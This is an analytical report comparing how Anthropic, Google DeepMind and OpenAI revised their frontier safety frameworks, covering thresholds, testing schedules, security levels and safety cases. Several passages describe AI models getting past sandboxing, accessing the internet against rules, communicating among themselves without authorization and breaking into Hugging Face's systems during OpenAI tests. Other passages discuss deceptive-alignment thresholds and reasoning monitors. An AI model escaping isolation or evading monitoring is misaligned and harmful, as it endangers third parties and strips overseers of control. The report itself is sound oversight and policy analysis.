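Anthropic did not say how far away the thresholds were. Its teams had earlier forecast a 30 percent chance that Claude 3 Opus would cross some yellow lines after three more months of elicitation work, which suggests that the model was not very far from these warning marks. The reassurance therefore depends on a wide gap between the warning marks and real danger.

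### The unproven safety buffer

The fourth shortfall concerned that gap. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain, which it did not name, "were not explicitly designed to establish" the sixfold buffer.

Testers might establish such a buffer by measuring a series of models of increasing size, plotting their scores against effective compute, and extending the curve to estimate the compute at which a model would become dangerous. They could then set the warning threshold at a sixth of that compute. This works only if the ability grows smoothly, because the curve from the smaller models gives little warning of an ability that appears suddenly.

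Anthropic said its techniques could not produce confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal for now because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later. The new policy dropped the sixfold figure, though it still described a precise buffer as "an aspirational goal." Testers must now informally forecast how much elicitation will improve and how the model will do on the same tasks in the next round.

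This explanation implies more than Anthropic admitted. If Anthropic could not confidently predict the size of a buffer, it could not have been confident of a sixfold buffer in its other domains either. It may at least have designed the tests for those domains with that buffer in mind, as it had for autonomy in 2023.

The buffer is also the most consequential of the four. Testers can soon finish a late round and add a missing technique the next time, but Anthropic had relied on the buffer in its thresholds to make up for weak elicitation, as it had said in the *Claude 3 Model Card*. It now admitted, though not in the announcement, that it could not measure that buffer.

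### The two lessons

Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking its compliance with them. It addressed three of the four shortfalls with more flexibility, by lengthening the interval, no longer fixing the tests in advance and dropping the numerical buffer. A longer interval was not the only possible remedy for a three-day overrun. The fourth shortfall, the missing elicitation techniques, called for better tracking.

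Anthropic did not call any of its procedures unworkable, in the review or in the new policy. It came closest when it said its techniques were not capable of the predictions that the buffer required. It also complained, more mildly, that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, and that specific methods could go out of date. It found it "more practical" to argue that a model was far from a threshold than to ask the board to approve every new test in advance. These milder complaints suggest that different rules would work better, but they fall well short of showing that the company could not follow the old ones. By its own account, it had missed the testing deadline once, by three days.

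The second lesson implies that the original system for tracking compliance had not worked well enough, although it was fairly demanding on paper. Anthropic had required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation." Anthropic did not say whether those reports had already noted any of the four shortfalls.

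In October, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would replace Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Both are co-founders. The company also began recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy.

Under the new rules, Anthropic also committed to investigating every potential breach that someone reports or that it otherwise finds, and to documenting what it does about confirmed ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer must promptly tell the board about any breach that poses a material risk, while breaches that add only minimal risk can wait for a quarterly summary. Anthropic judged that all four of the 2024 shortfalls were minimal, so they could all have waited for that summary. It also promised to periodically publish information about internal reports of possible breaches.

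Finally, Anthropic promised to review its compliance internally more often than outside reviewers do, which will be roughly once a year. The outside reviewers will look only at procedure, not "substantive outcomes." They could easily spot a late round of tests, but how much technical judgment Anthropic lets them exercise would determine whether they noticed that testers had left out a standard technique or that a safety margin had no calculation behind it.

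## Google DeepMind's stated lessons

Google DeepMind published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, almost nine months after the first. The accompanying post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), attributes the new version to consultations with experts in industry, academia and government and to the company's experience applying the first version to models such as Gemini 2.0. The post does not mention any rules that were hard to follow, tests that misled staff or missed deadlines, whereas Anthropic had listed four shortfalls of its own the previous October.

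Google DeepMind probably had little experience to draw on, because it replaced the first version of its framework at about the time it had planned to finish implementing it. Outsiders also had little to check. According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google had not published a model card, a summary of how a developer built and tested a model, for Gemini 2.0 Flash by 3 April. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated 15 April, ten weeks after the company cited its work on Gemini 2.0.

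Two of the three main changes Google DeepMind made in February 2025 have a clearer source in the first version of the framework. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, announced in May 2024, ends with a list of future work that includes matching each threshold to a level of security and protecting against AI systems that act "adversarially against humans." The company deserves credit for doing what it had planned, but it made these plans before it used the framework, so they can't be lessons from using it.

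### A security level for each threshold

In version 1.0, the company had set out five levels of protection for model weights without matching them to thresholds. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), it switched to a scale from RAND, an American research organization, and recommended a level for every misuse threshold:

- level 2 for significant help with a mass-casualty CBRN attack, and for both cyberattack thresholds
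- level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace
- level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) later gave examples of security measures for protecting model weights. Level 2 may include access controls, secure storage and monitoring for suspicious activity. Level 3 adds measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 isolates the weights further.

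The company based the levels on arguments about who would steal a model and what they would do with it. It thought the groups that would gain most from help with weapons had few resources and were unlikely to be able to steal the weights. It also thought cyber defenses might improve along with cyberattacks, so the net harm from a theft was unclear and expensive security was hard to justify. But it thought a thief who took a model that could automate AI research might soon build something far more dangerous. The company credited "wider research" for these levels and cited no attempted theft, security drill or difficulty in protecting Gemini 2.0.

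The argument about weapons has a gap, because the people who steal the weights need not be the ones who carry out an attack. A skilled group could post the stolen weights online for anyone to download. The company acknowledged that such a leak could be highly damaging, but still settled on level 2. That may have been a lower standard than before, because the first level above ordinary practice on the company's old scale corresponded roughly to RAND's level 3. The two versions cite different RAND publications, so the numbers may not match exactly, but the company did not explain the difference.

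Google DeepMind also changed what it promised. In version 1.0, it said it would ensure that no model reached a threshold without "appropriate" security, but it didn't define "appropriate." Version 2.0 defined the term, but the company presented the definitions as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply," and said it might adjust them if, for example, equally capable models were already widely available and had done no demonstrable harm. The earlier promise was not very firm either. A critic complained in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* that version 1.0 often used the word "aim" but never used "commit."

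### The collective-action argument

Google DeepMind defended its approach by calling security a collective-action problem. One developer's precautions do much less good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another developer.

A made-up example shows the force of this. Suppose five developers hold equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights to a thief. The chance that at least one model gets out is

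- 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67% if nobody improves
- 1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59% if one developer makes theft impossible
- 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10% if all five cut their own risk to 2 percent

In the second case, only one developer pays for perfect security, which reduces the overall risk by eight percentage points but probably slows that developer's research.

This is a good reason to press for common standards. In version 2.0, however, Google DeepMind also used it to make its own commitment conditional, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." If every developer sets that condition, none is obliged to adopt the protocols before the others do. Google DeepMind could have committed to the protocols unconditionally and still urged other developers to adopt them.

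The argument also justifies only part of the exception, because it holds only if rivals have comparable models. If Google DeepMind is the first to build a model that can automate AI research, its weights are the only ones of that kind to steal, and the whole risk depends on its own security. The leading developer therefore has the weakest excuse for waiting, but version 2.0 does not treat that case differently. The reasoning also applies less well to testing, which is another of the framework's protocols, because a company can find out what its own model can do whether or not its competitors test theirs.

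In version 3.0, the company removed the sentence about depending on others but said it could judge its security adequate if it matched the security "applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles." Google DeepMind could therefore still fall below its own recommended security level without breaking its rules if a rival protects a comparable model poorly.

### Safety cases before release

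The February 2025 procedure for releasing a dangerous model is based on a safety case, a written argument, open to assessment, that safeguards have reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, staff develop and test safeguards such as refusal training and misuse filters, then write the case. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Staff update it afterward as they learn more about attacks.

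Version 1.0 had reserved most of this procedure for one of its four deployment levels. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that the procedure also suited the most serious risks, where the old rules had called for preventing all access to the ability, and was "worth applying to all CCLs" (Critical Capability Levels). This is a reasonable argument about rule design, but it doesn't rest on experience, and the company probably had none that was relevant. By its later account, Gemini 2.5 models were the first to trigger its alerts for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, so it would not have applied the old deployment rules to Gemini 2.0 in either domain.

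The new procedure was stricter in requiring a safety case for every misuse threshold, but the company no longer had to set a target in advance for how robust the safeguards must be. The procedure also applied only to "general availability," meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions, so it did not cover previews and experimental releases.

### Models that undermine human control

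Version 1.0 dealt almost entirely with people misusing models. Version 2.0 added an exploratory section on what the company called deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and set two thresholds for it. A model reaches the lower threshold when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that nobody can rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. The company's remedy is an automated monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of scheming. A model reaches the upper threshold when such a monitor is no longer enough. The company had no remedy for that case and listed it as future work.

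Google DeepMind expressed no opinion on how likely deceptive alignment was, and did not report having seen it in Gemini. The closest it came to describing experience was in an interview with Helen King, its senior director of responsibility, for Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). King said that new reasoning models might give more insight into how models work, as when a school exam requires students to explain their thinking. Her comment was about the field in general, and it was hopeful, since monitoring a model's written reasoning helps only if that reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

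The company dropped its autonomy threshold at the same time. That threshold had covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. It said the new section covered most of the advanced risk, and its threat models suggested that misuse of such a model would need no extra deployment safeguards.

### The testing schedule

In one of the largest changes in version 2.0, the company dropped its sixfold-compute and three-month testing intervals. It instead intended to test its most powerful models "regularly," as well as any model that might represent an exceptional jump. The announcement does not mention this change, and the framework does not explain it.

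The schedule matters because the company still defined its alarms by the time until the next round of tests. Without a fixed interval between rounds, outsiders can't tell how much warning the alarms are meant to give.

Tom Lue, the company's general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor that tests had to evolve because developers had learned to make models more capable by having them do more computation while answering, and because agents that use tools were on the way. This might partly explain the change to the testing schedule, since effective compute describes a model's training and can miss such gains. But it is a reason to add a new trigger for testing, and it doesn't explain dropping the three-month interval. Lue was also talking about evaluations and safeguards in general, not about the schedule.

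### Version 3.0 and the Deep Think alarm

In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 incorporated "lessons learned from implementing previous versions," but they didn't name any of the lessons. They attributed a new threshold for harmful manipulation to the company's research on the subject. The threshold concerns a model's power to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Version 3.0 also extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly accelerate AI research, because such models could do harm inside the company before release.

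Google DeepMind made other changes in version 3.0 that it did not present as lessons. It promised a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model, and more assessments if later versions became materially more capable. This is firmer than testing "regularly," though it ties the assessments mainly to release. The company also required an approved safety case for external deployments generally, not just for general availability. But it deleted its statement about putting work on hold, which it had already weakened in version 2.0 to say only that its response "may involve" stopping. Version 3.0 has only criteria for when the risk of further development or deployment is acceptable.

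Some thresholds also became harder for outsiders to check. Version 2.0 set one cyberattack threshold at a tenfold reduction in an attacker's costs, while version 3.0 refers to "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm "at severe scale." The threshold for accelerating AI research used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress, and now covers only one that "has been used" to do so.

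Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave a more concrete account. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off the CBRN alarm. At first the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level itself, but further analysis persuaded it that the model had not. It then revised its methods, which had concentrated on a model's abilities in isolation, to estimate the additional harm a model might cause in the real world. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alarm.

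This is the best example of a possible lesson in any of Google DeepMind's accounts, because a test result raised a question about what the test measured. The company also had supporting evidence from experts who tried to get help with weapons from Gemini 3 Pro and found that it mostly saved time and rarely provided enough detail to act on. But the model had improved on a set of biology questions and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting, so reduced knowledge probably doesn't explain why the alarm stopped going off. Scoring Gemini 3 Pro under the old rules as well would have shown how much of the difference came from the new method. The company still kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

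In the same report, Google DeepMind said it had retired several cybersecurity tests because they added little to what its main benchmark already showed. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of that benchmark and none of the 13 in the second, but it still triggered the cybersecurity alert.

### Version 3.1

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). The company added a paragraph about version 3.1 to the September 2025 post and listed six changes at the end of the framework, but did not connect any of them to events under version 3.0.

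The main addition is a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons. The other has almost the same definition as the lower deceptive-alignment threshold of 2025, so an ability the company once classed as critical is now in the lower tier. The rules for it still became stronger in practice. Version 3.0 had called the whole approach to deceptive alignment "illustrative only," whereas version 3.1 requires periodic risk assessments once a model reaches the threshold. The company dropped the upper deceptive-alignment threshold, for which it had never had a remedy.

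Google DeepMind also raised the recommended security for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation to "Security Level 2+," which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But it barely changed the reasons given beside each threshold. It still argued that the groups most likely to benefit from weapons advice were unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft, the same argument it had used for Level 2. The higher standard may well be right, but the company didn't explain why it made the change.

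A member of GovAI, reviewing the update in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed both changes but found the new governance section thin. The section does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also pointed out that the company had no firm rules on when to involve outside experts. The reviewer thought the clearer description of risk management showed how Google was meeting some of its legal obligations, so regulation may explain some of the revisions better than experience does.

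### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The company's most public difficulty in this period came when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) says that Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for major new models, and had made similar pledges at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the documents were "forthcoming." TechCrunch reported that Google regarded the release as "experimental" and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available.

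Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, three weeks after the model. It lists Frontier Safety Framework tests among the company's completed evaluations but gives no results from them. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon." An AI governance expert quoted by Kahn and Nolan (2025) called the card "meager" and "worrisome."

A longer report appeared in late June. On 29 August, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter about the delay. The lawmakers asked Google DeepMind to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety results on a fixed timetable. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the model's testers.

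The delay did not violate the framework, because Version 2.0 contained no promise to publish test results, only an aim to share information with governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk. But the missing results were relevant. According to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro report, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the company's cyber alarm, although it did not reach the critical level. The April card did not include this information, and the Gemini 3 Pro report is unclear about whether the March version had already set off the alarm.

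Version 3.0 appeared a little over three weeks after the lawmakers' letter. Flynn and colleagues did not mention the delay in their post, and neither version 3.0 nor 3.1 sets a timetable for publishing results. The broader rule on external deployments answers part of the lawmakers' complaint, since a public preview now counts for the company's internal reviews, but the company did not present it as a response. Its reporting has become much fuller. It published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's framework tests, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers thresholds, elicitation and outside testing for each kind of misuse.

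Those reports assess models. None of the four versions of the framework or the posts announcing them includes a review of whether Google DeepMind followed its own rules, and the list of frameworks and safety reports on its website in July 2026 did not include one either. Since version 3.0, the company has promised to assess its "adherence to the Framework" at least once a year, but the assessment goes to internal governance bodies, and the company has not promised to publish it.

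## OpenAI's stated lessons, from the 2025 update to the 2026 rewrite

OpenAI worked under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework for sixteen months. It published version 2 on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it had "learned a great deal" from its own testing, outside experts and the wider field. Like Google DeepMind ten weeks earlier, it named no missed deadlines or broken rules. Its next lessons, published in August 2026 after some of its models had broken into another company's systems, were much more specific.

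### What OpenAI had learned by April 2025

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that its models had so far been safe in the areas it tracked because, even without safeguards, they weren't capable enough to pose severe risks. So although OpenAI had tested many models under the framework by then, it had never needed safeguards to make a dangerous one fit for release.

At least two of the changes do seem to have come from practice. OpenAI dropped the low and medium risk levels because they had played no operational part in its work. It also abandoned what it called the "flawed approach" of checking safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI didn't explain the flaw, but a model trained to refuse will score badly on questions about weapons, and the low score shows only that it refused those questions when asked in that way. The score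 doesn't measure how long a determined user would need to get around the refusals, or whether protections outside the model, such as account bans, would work.

Under version 2, staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, match each one to safeguards, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews alongside a Capabilities Report before advising the company's leadership. This process is the closest OpenAI came in 2025 to admitting that one of its rules had been wrong.

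OpenAI acknowledged taking some lessons from competitors. It noted that the two reports paralleled Anthropic's October 2024 policy, and that a framework from Meta had helped shape its new criteria for choosing which risks to track.

OpenAI gave a weaker reason for putting less weight on safety drills, the rehearsals for fast-moving emergencies that the beta had recommended at least once a year. It said it would instead attack its own safeguards continuously, an approach it considered "more durable." It did not say whether it had ever held a drill. Attacking safeguards doesn't give staff practice in deciding who must raise an alarm and who can stop a run, and in 2026 OpenAI listed slow escalation among its failures.

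The company also moved toward automated testing. Every model the framework covers now goes through a set of automated tests, with scores fixed in advance as warning signs. If a model stays below those scores, the advisory group may stop there. Otherwise it can order a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or probing by human experts. OpenAI said slow tests could not keep up because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the change followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance." OpenAI gave no example of a deep dive confirming or contradicting an automated result, which would have been the most useful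 evidence on this point.

### Two levels and five criteria

A model now reaches the High level if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical level if it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. The company had not yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model, and its rule was to "halt further development" of such a model until it had. It expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

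OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three categories that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI moved several other risks, including self-replication and nuclear weapons, to a list for further research. It said nobody can fully study the nuclear risk without access to classified information.

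OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. The beta had said that a model at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and had called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states." OpenAI now said that persuasion didn't fit its five criteria, without saying which it failed, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The best defense of the change is probably that persuasion does its damage gradually and is hard to measure. But the definition of severe harm had barely changed since 2023, so a weapon for controlling nation-states ought still to qualify.

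The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion calls for a response from society but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He wanted persuasion at least on the research list. Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's five months later, when it added its threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

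### Changes missing from the list

OpenAI ended version 2 with a list of twelve key changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed that the list did not mention that OpenAI had dropped the beta's promise to test models fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Version 2 instead gave fine-tuning as an example of what OpenAI would do if it planned to release a model's weights. Adler wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments." He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are needed, and he had some praise for the update, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. But he objected that OpenAI had not listed the change. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to him.

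Adler was right about the list. Its nearest entry, "more detail on our capability elicitation approach," sounds like an addition. The new rule is defensible up to a point, since customers who can't retrain a model can't use abilities that only retraining would bring out. OpenAI also still tests versions of its models that almost never refuse. But someone who stole the weights could retrain the model freely. OpenAI uses these test results to decide how tightly to guard the weights, so it may now be judging the danger of theft from tests of what people can do without the weights.

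The company also failed to list its removal of the beta's rule that required testing whenever effective compute more than doubled. An early review, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had judged the rule wiser than Anthropic's fourfold interval, provided OpenAI could stick to it. It cited evidence that one ability had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Testing at every doubling would mean at least two rounds of tests during such an increase, while testing at every fourfold increase might mean only one.

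Version 2 contains no compute trigger. OpenAI now tests mainly before deployments, including internal use of agents substantially more capable than earlier ones. It will test a model still in training only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI did not explain the change or report whether it had followed the doubling rule. Part of the reason may be that, as OpenAI remarked, models can improve without major training runs, and compute is a poorer guide to ability when they do. But as with Google DeepMind's similar argument in February, that doesn't explain dropping the old trigger.

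Some of the unlisted changes made the rules stricter. In the beta, a model reached the critical level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects." Under version 2 it only has to do this in many well-defended critical systems, so the strongest safeguards apply sooner. A model could also qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, and that wording stayed the same. OpenAI judged its Astra model by the newer text in 2026. Under the old text, OpenAI would have had more room to argue that Astra fell short of the critical level. The biology rules became looser, because being able to help anyone, regardless of training, create a known threat no longer puts a model at the critical level.

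### The clause about rivals

OpenAI listed its new rule on competitors, under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

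These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's October 2024 footnote, which applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold. They can still be easy to meet, because a second dangerous model may add little to the total risk once one is freely available, and a rival with almost no safeguards is easy to outdo. The Safety Advisory Group also weighs "the baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI did not commit to giving public notice of that judgment, so a competitor's carelessness could influence a release without anyone invoking the clause. The company based the clause on what competitors might do in future and cited no case in which the old rule had caused a problem.

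Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticized Anthropic's 2024 rewrite, had a mixed first reaction in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought OpenAI now better understood how tests and safeguards fit together, and he welcomed its attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. But he said OpenAI generally hadn't specified how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

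### Astra and the two-week pause

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to this view the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

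OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was certain, but it is harder to tell whether it followed its rule exactly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Version 2 of the framework, however, required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra was going ahead under the new controls, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. That would comply with the rule if OpenAI had already settled on a Critical standard internally, but version 2 describes safeguards only for the High level, and the August announcements do not identify a formal standard for Critical.

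OpenAI formally designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and link them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra.

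OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the pause the company's first in any development over safety concerns.

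OpenAI's explanations for the new safeguards and the two-week pause vary. It told reporters on 18 August that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," although the incident had made them more urgent. Eight days later it presented them as a response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. In September, it wrote that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. OpenAI's first safety pause therefore seems to have been prompted more by a break-in than by a threshold in its framework, though the threshold had a clearer effect on Astra itself.

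### The gap in monitoring

In the August announcement, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, mainly its internal use of frontier models and its frontier training runs. The research model behind most of the break-in was running in a test, and nobody was monitoring it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

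That explanation suggests that OpenAI's approach was circular. It runs dangerous-capability tests because it doesn't yet know what a model can do, but it had been deciding how closely to watch those tests based on what it expected the model to do. The old rule about doubling compute would not have solved this, because more frequent tests without better containment would have given the models more chances to escape.

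OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was comparable in scale to the model behind the break-in. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

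The company said that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, inference being the computation a model does to produce output. That is less than a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. If the company monitored half of its inference, for example, monitoring would add about 10 percent to its total inference compute. This is still a substantial recurring expense, so it is better evidence of a change in priorities than a new sentence in a policy would be.

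### Lessons from an incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. It reported that OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests, and that as early as late May an internal team had noticed agents communicating with each other without authorization and accessing the internet when this was forbidden. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the early signs "should have triggered an earlier response," and promised clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a run.

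Nothing in the April 2025 update is this specific. One reason may be that OpenAI had less choice about disclosure in 2026. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. When a company learns from routine use that a test was weak or a deadline unrealistic, usually no victim has its own records, so the company can decide how much to disclose.

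An incident also makes a proposed safeguard easier to test, because engineers can run it on what happened. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This result may overstate how well the monitoring works, since OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior. The company also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 percent of the trials, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI noted that future incidents may not resemble this one.

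Fifteen months before the break-in, OpenAI had warned in version 2's table of thresholds that a model able to get past sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems) or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, it had required safeguards against misbehavior during "large-scale internal deployment." It is unclear whether a large internal test counts as a deployment, and OpenAI did not address in its August post whether it had complied with the framework. In July, OpenAI mostly learned that a risk it had already identified had occurred, and that its safeguards did not cover the setting where it happened.

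### The rewritten framework

The incident and Astra together quickly changed OpenAI's view of the framework. In its legal-compliance document, published in late May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August it wanted a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way and that most of the existing text dated from 2023.

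OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, set out early guidelines for the safety documentation the company thinks developers should be required to have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described OpenAI's safeguards at each stage from research to public release. In 2025, the company had expected to revise its framework before any model became Critical, but when it designated Astra Critical in September 2026, it still linked to the April 2025 version as the framework it was applying.

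## The case that the lessons are real and justify revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made the most detailed case that a developer had learned from its framework. It replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which removed the implied promise to pause whenever Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic had reviewed its compliance with the policy in October 2024, but this time it reviewed whether the rules had achieved what it wanted, and concluded that in some respects they had not.

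GovAI credits Holden Karnofsky with leading the rewrite. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, and began pushing for this change a month later. Speaking only for himself, he published a long defense of the new version the day it came out. He was defending his own work and his employer, but he also knew better than any outsider how the old rules operated, and he took some of the blame for their faults. He thought the rewrite mainly corrected design flaws. He did not think current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, or that Anthropic had only just noticed how little regulation was coming.

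### Four hopes from 2023

Anthropic listed four ways in which it had hoped the original policy would reduce risk:

- Its own staff would treat safeguards as requirements for training and releasing models, and would build them faster as a result.
- Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might grow into industry standards or laws.
- When a model reached a capability threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act.
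- By the time models needed safeguards too demanding for one company, governments would see the danger and help.

Anthropic judged that the policy had the intended effect on its own staff, who built increasingly accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons in order to meet the ASL-3 standard for releasing models. The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 and considered the burden on its operations reasonable.

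Anthropic also counted other companies' imitation as a success, citing the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and similar classifiers against biological weapons that some companies have since built. By early 2026, according to GovAI, 11 companies besides Anthropic had frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. How much of this Anthropic caused is unclear, because METR was promoting the same idea. Companies can copy exemptions as well as safeguards. By April 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made some of their commitments depend on what rivals did, as Anthropic had in October 2024.

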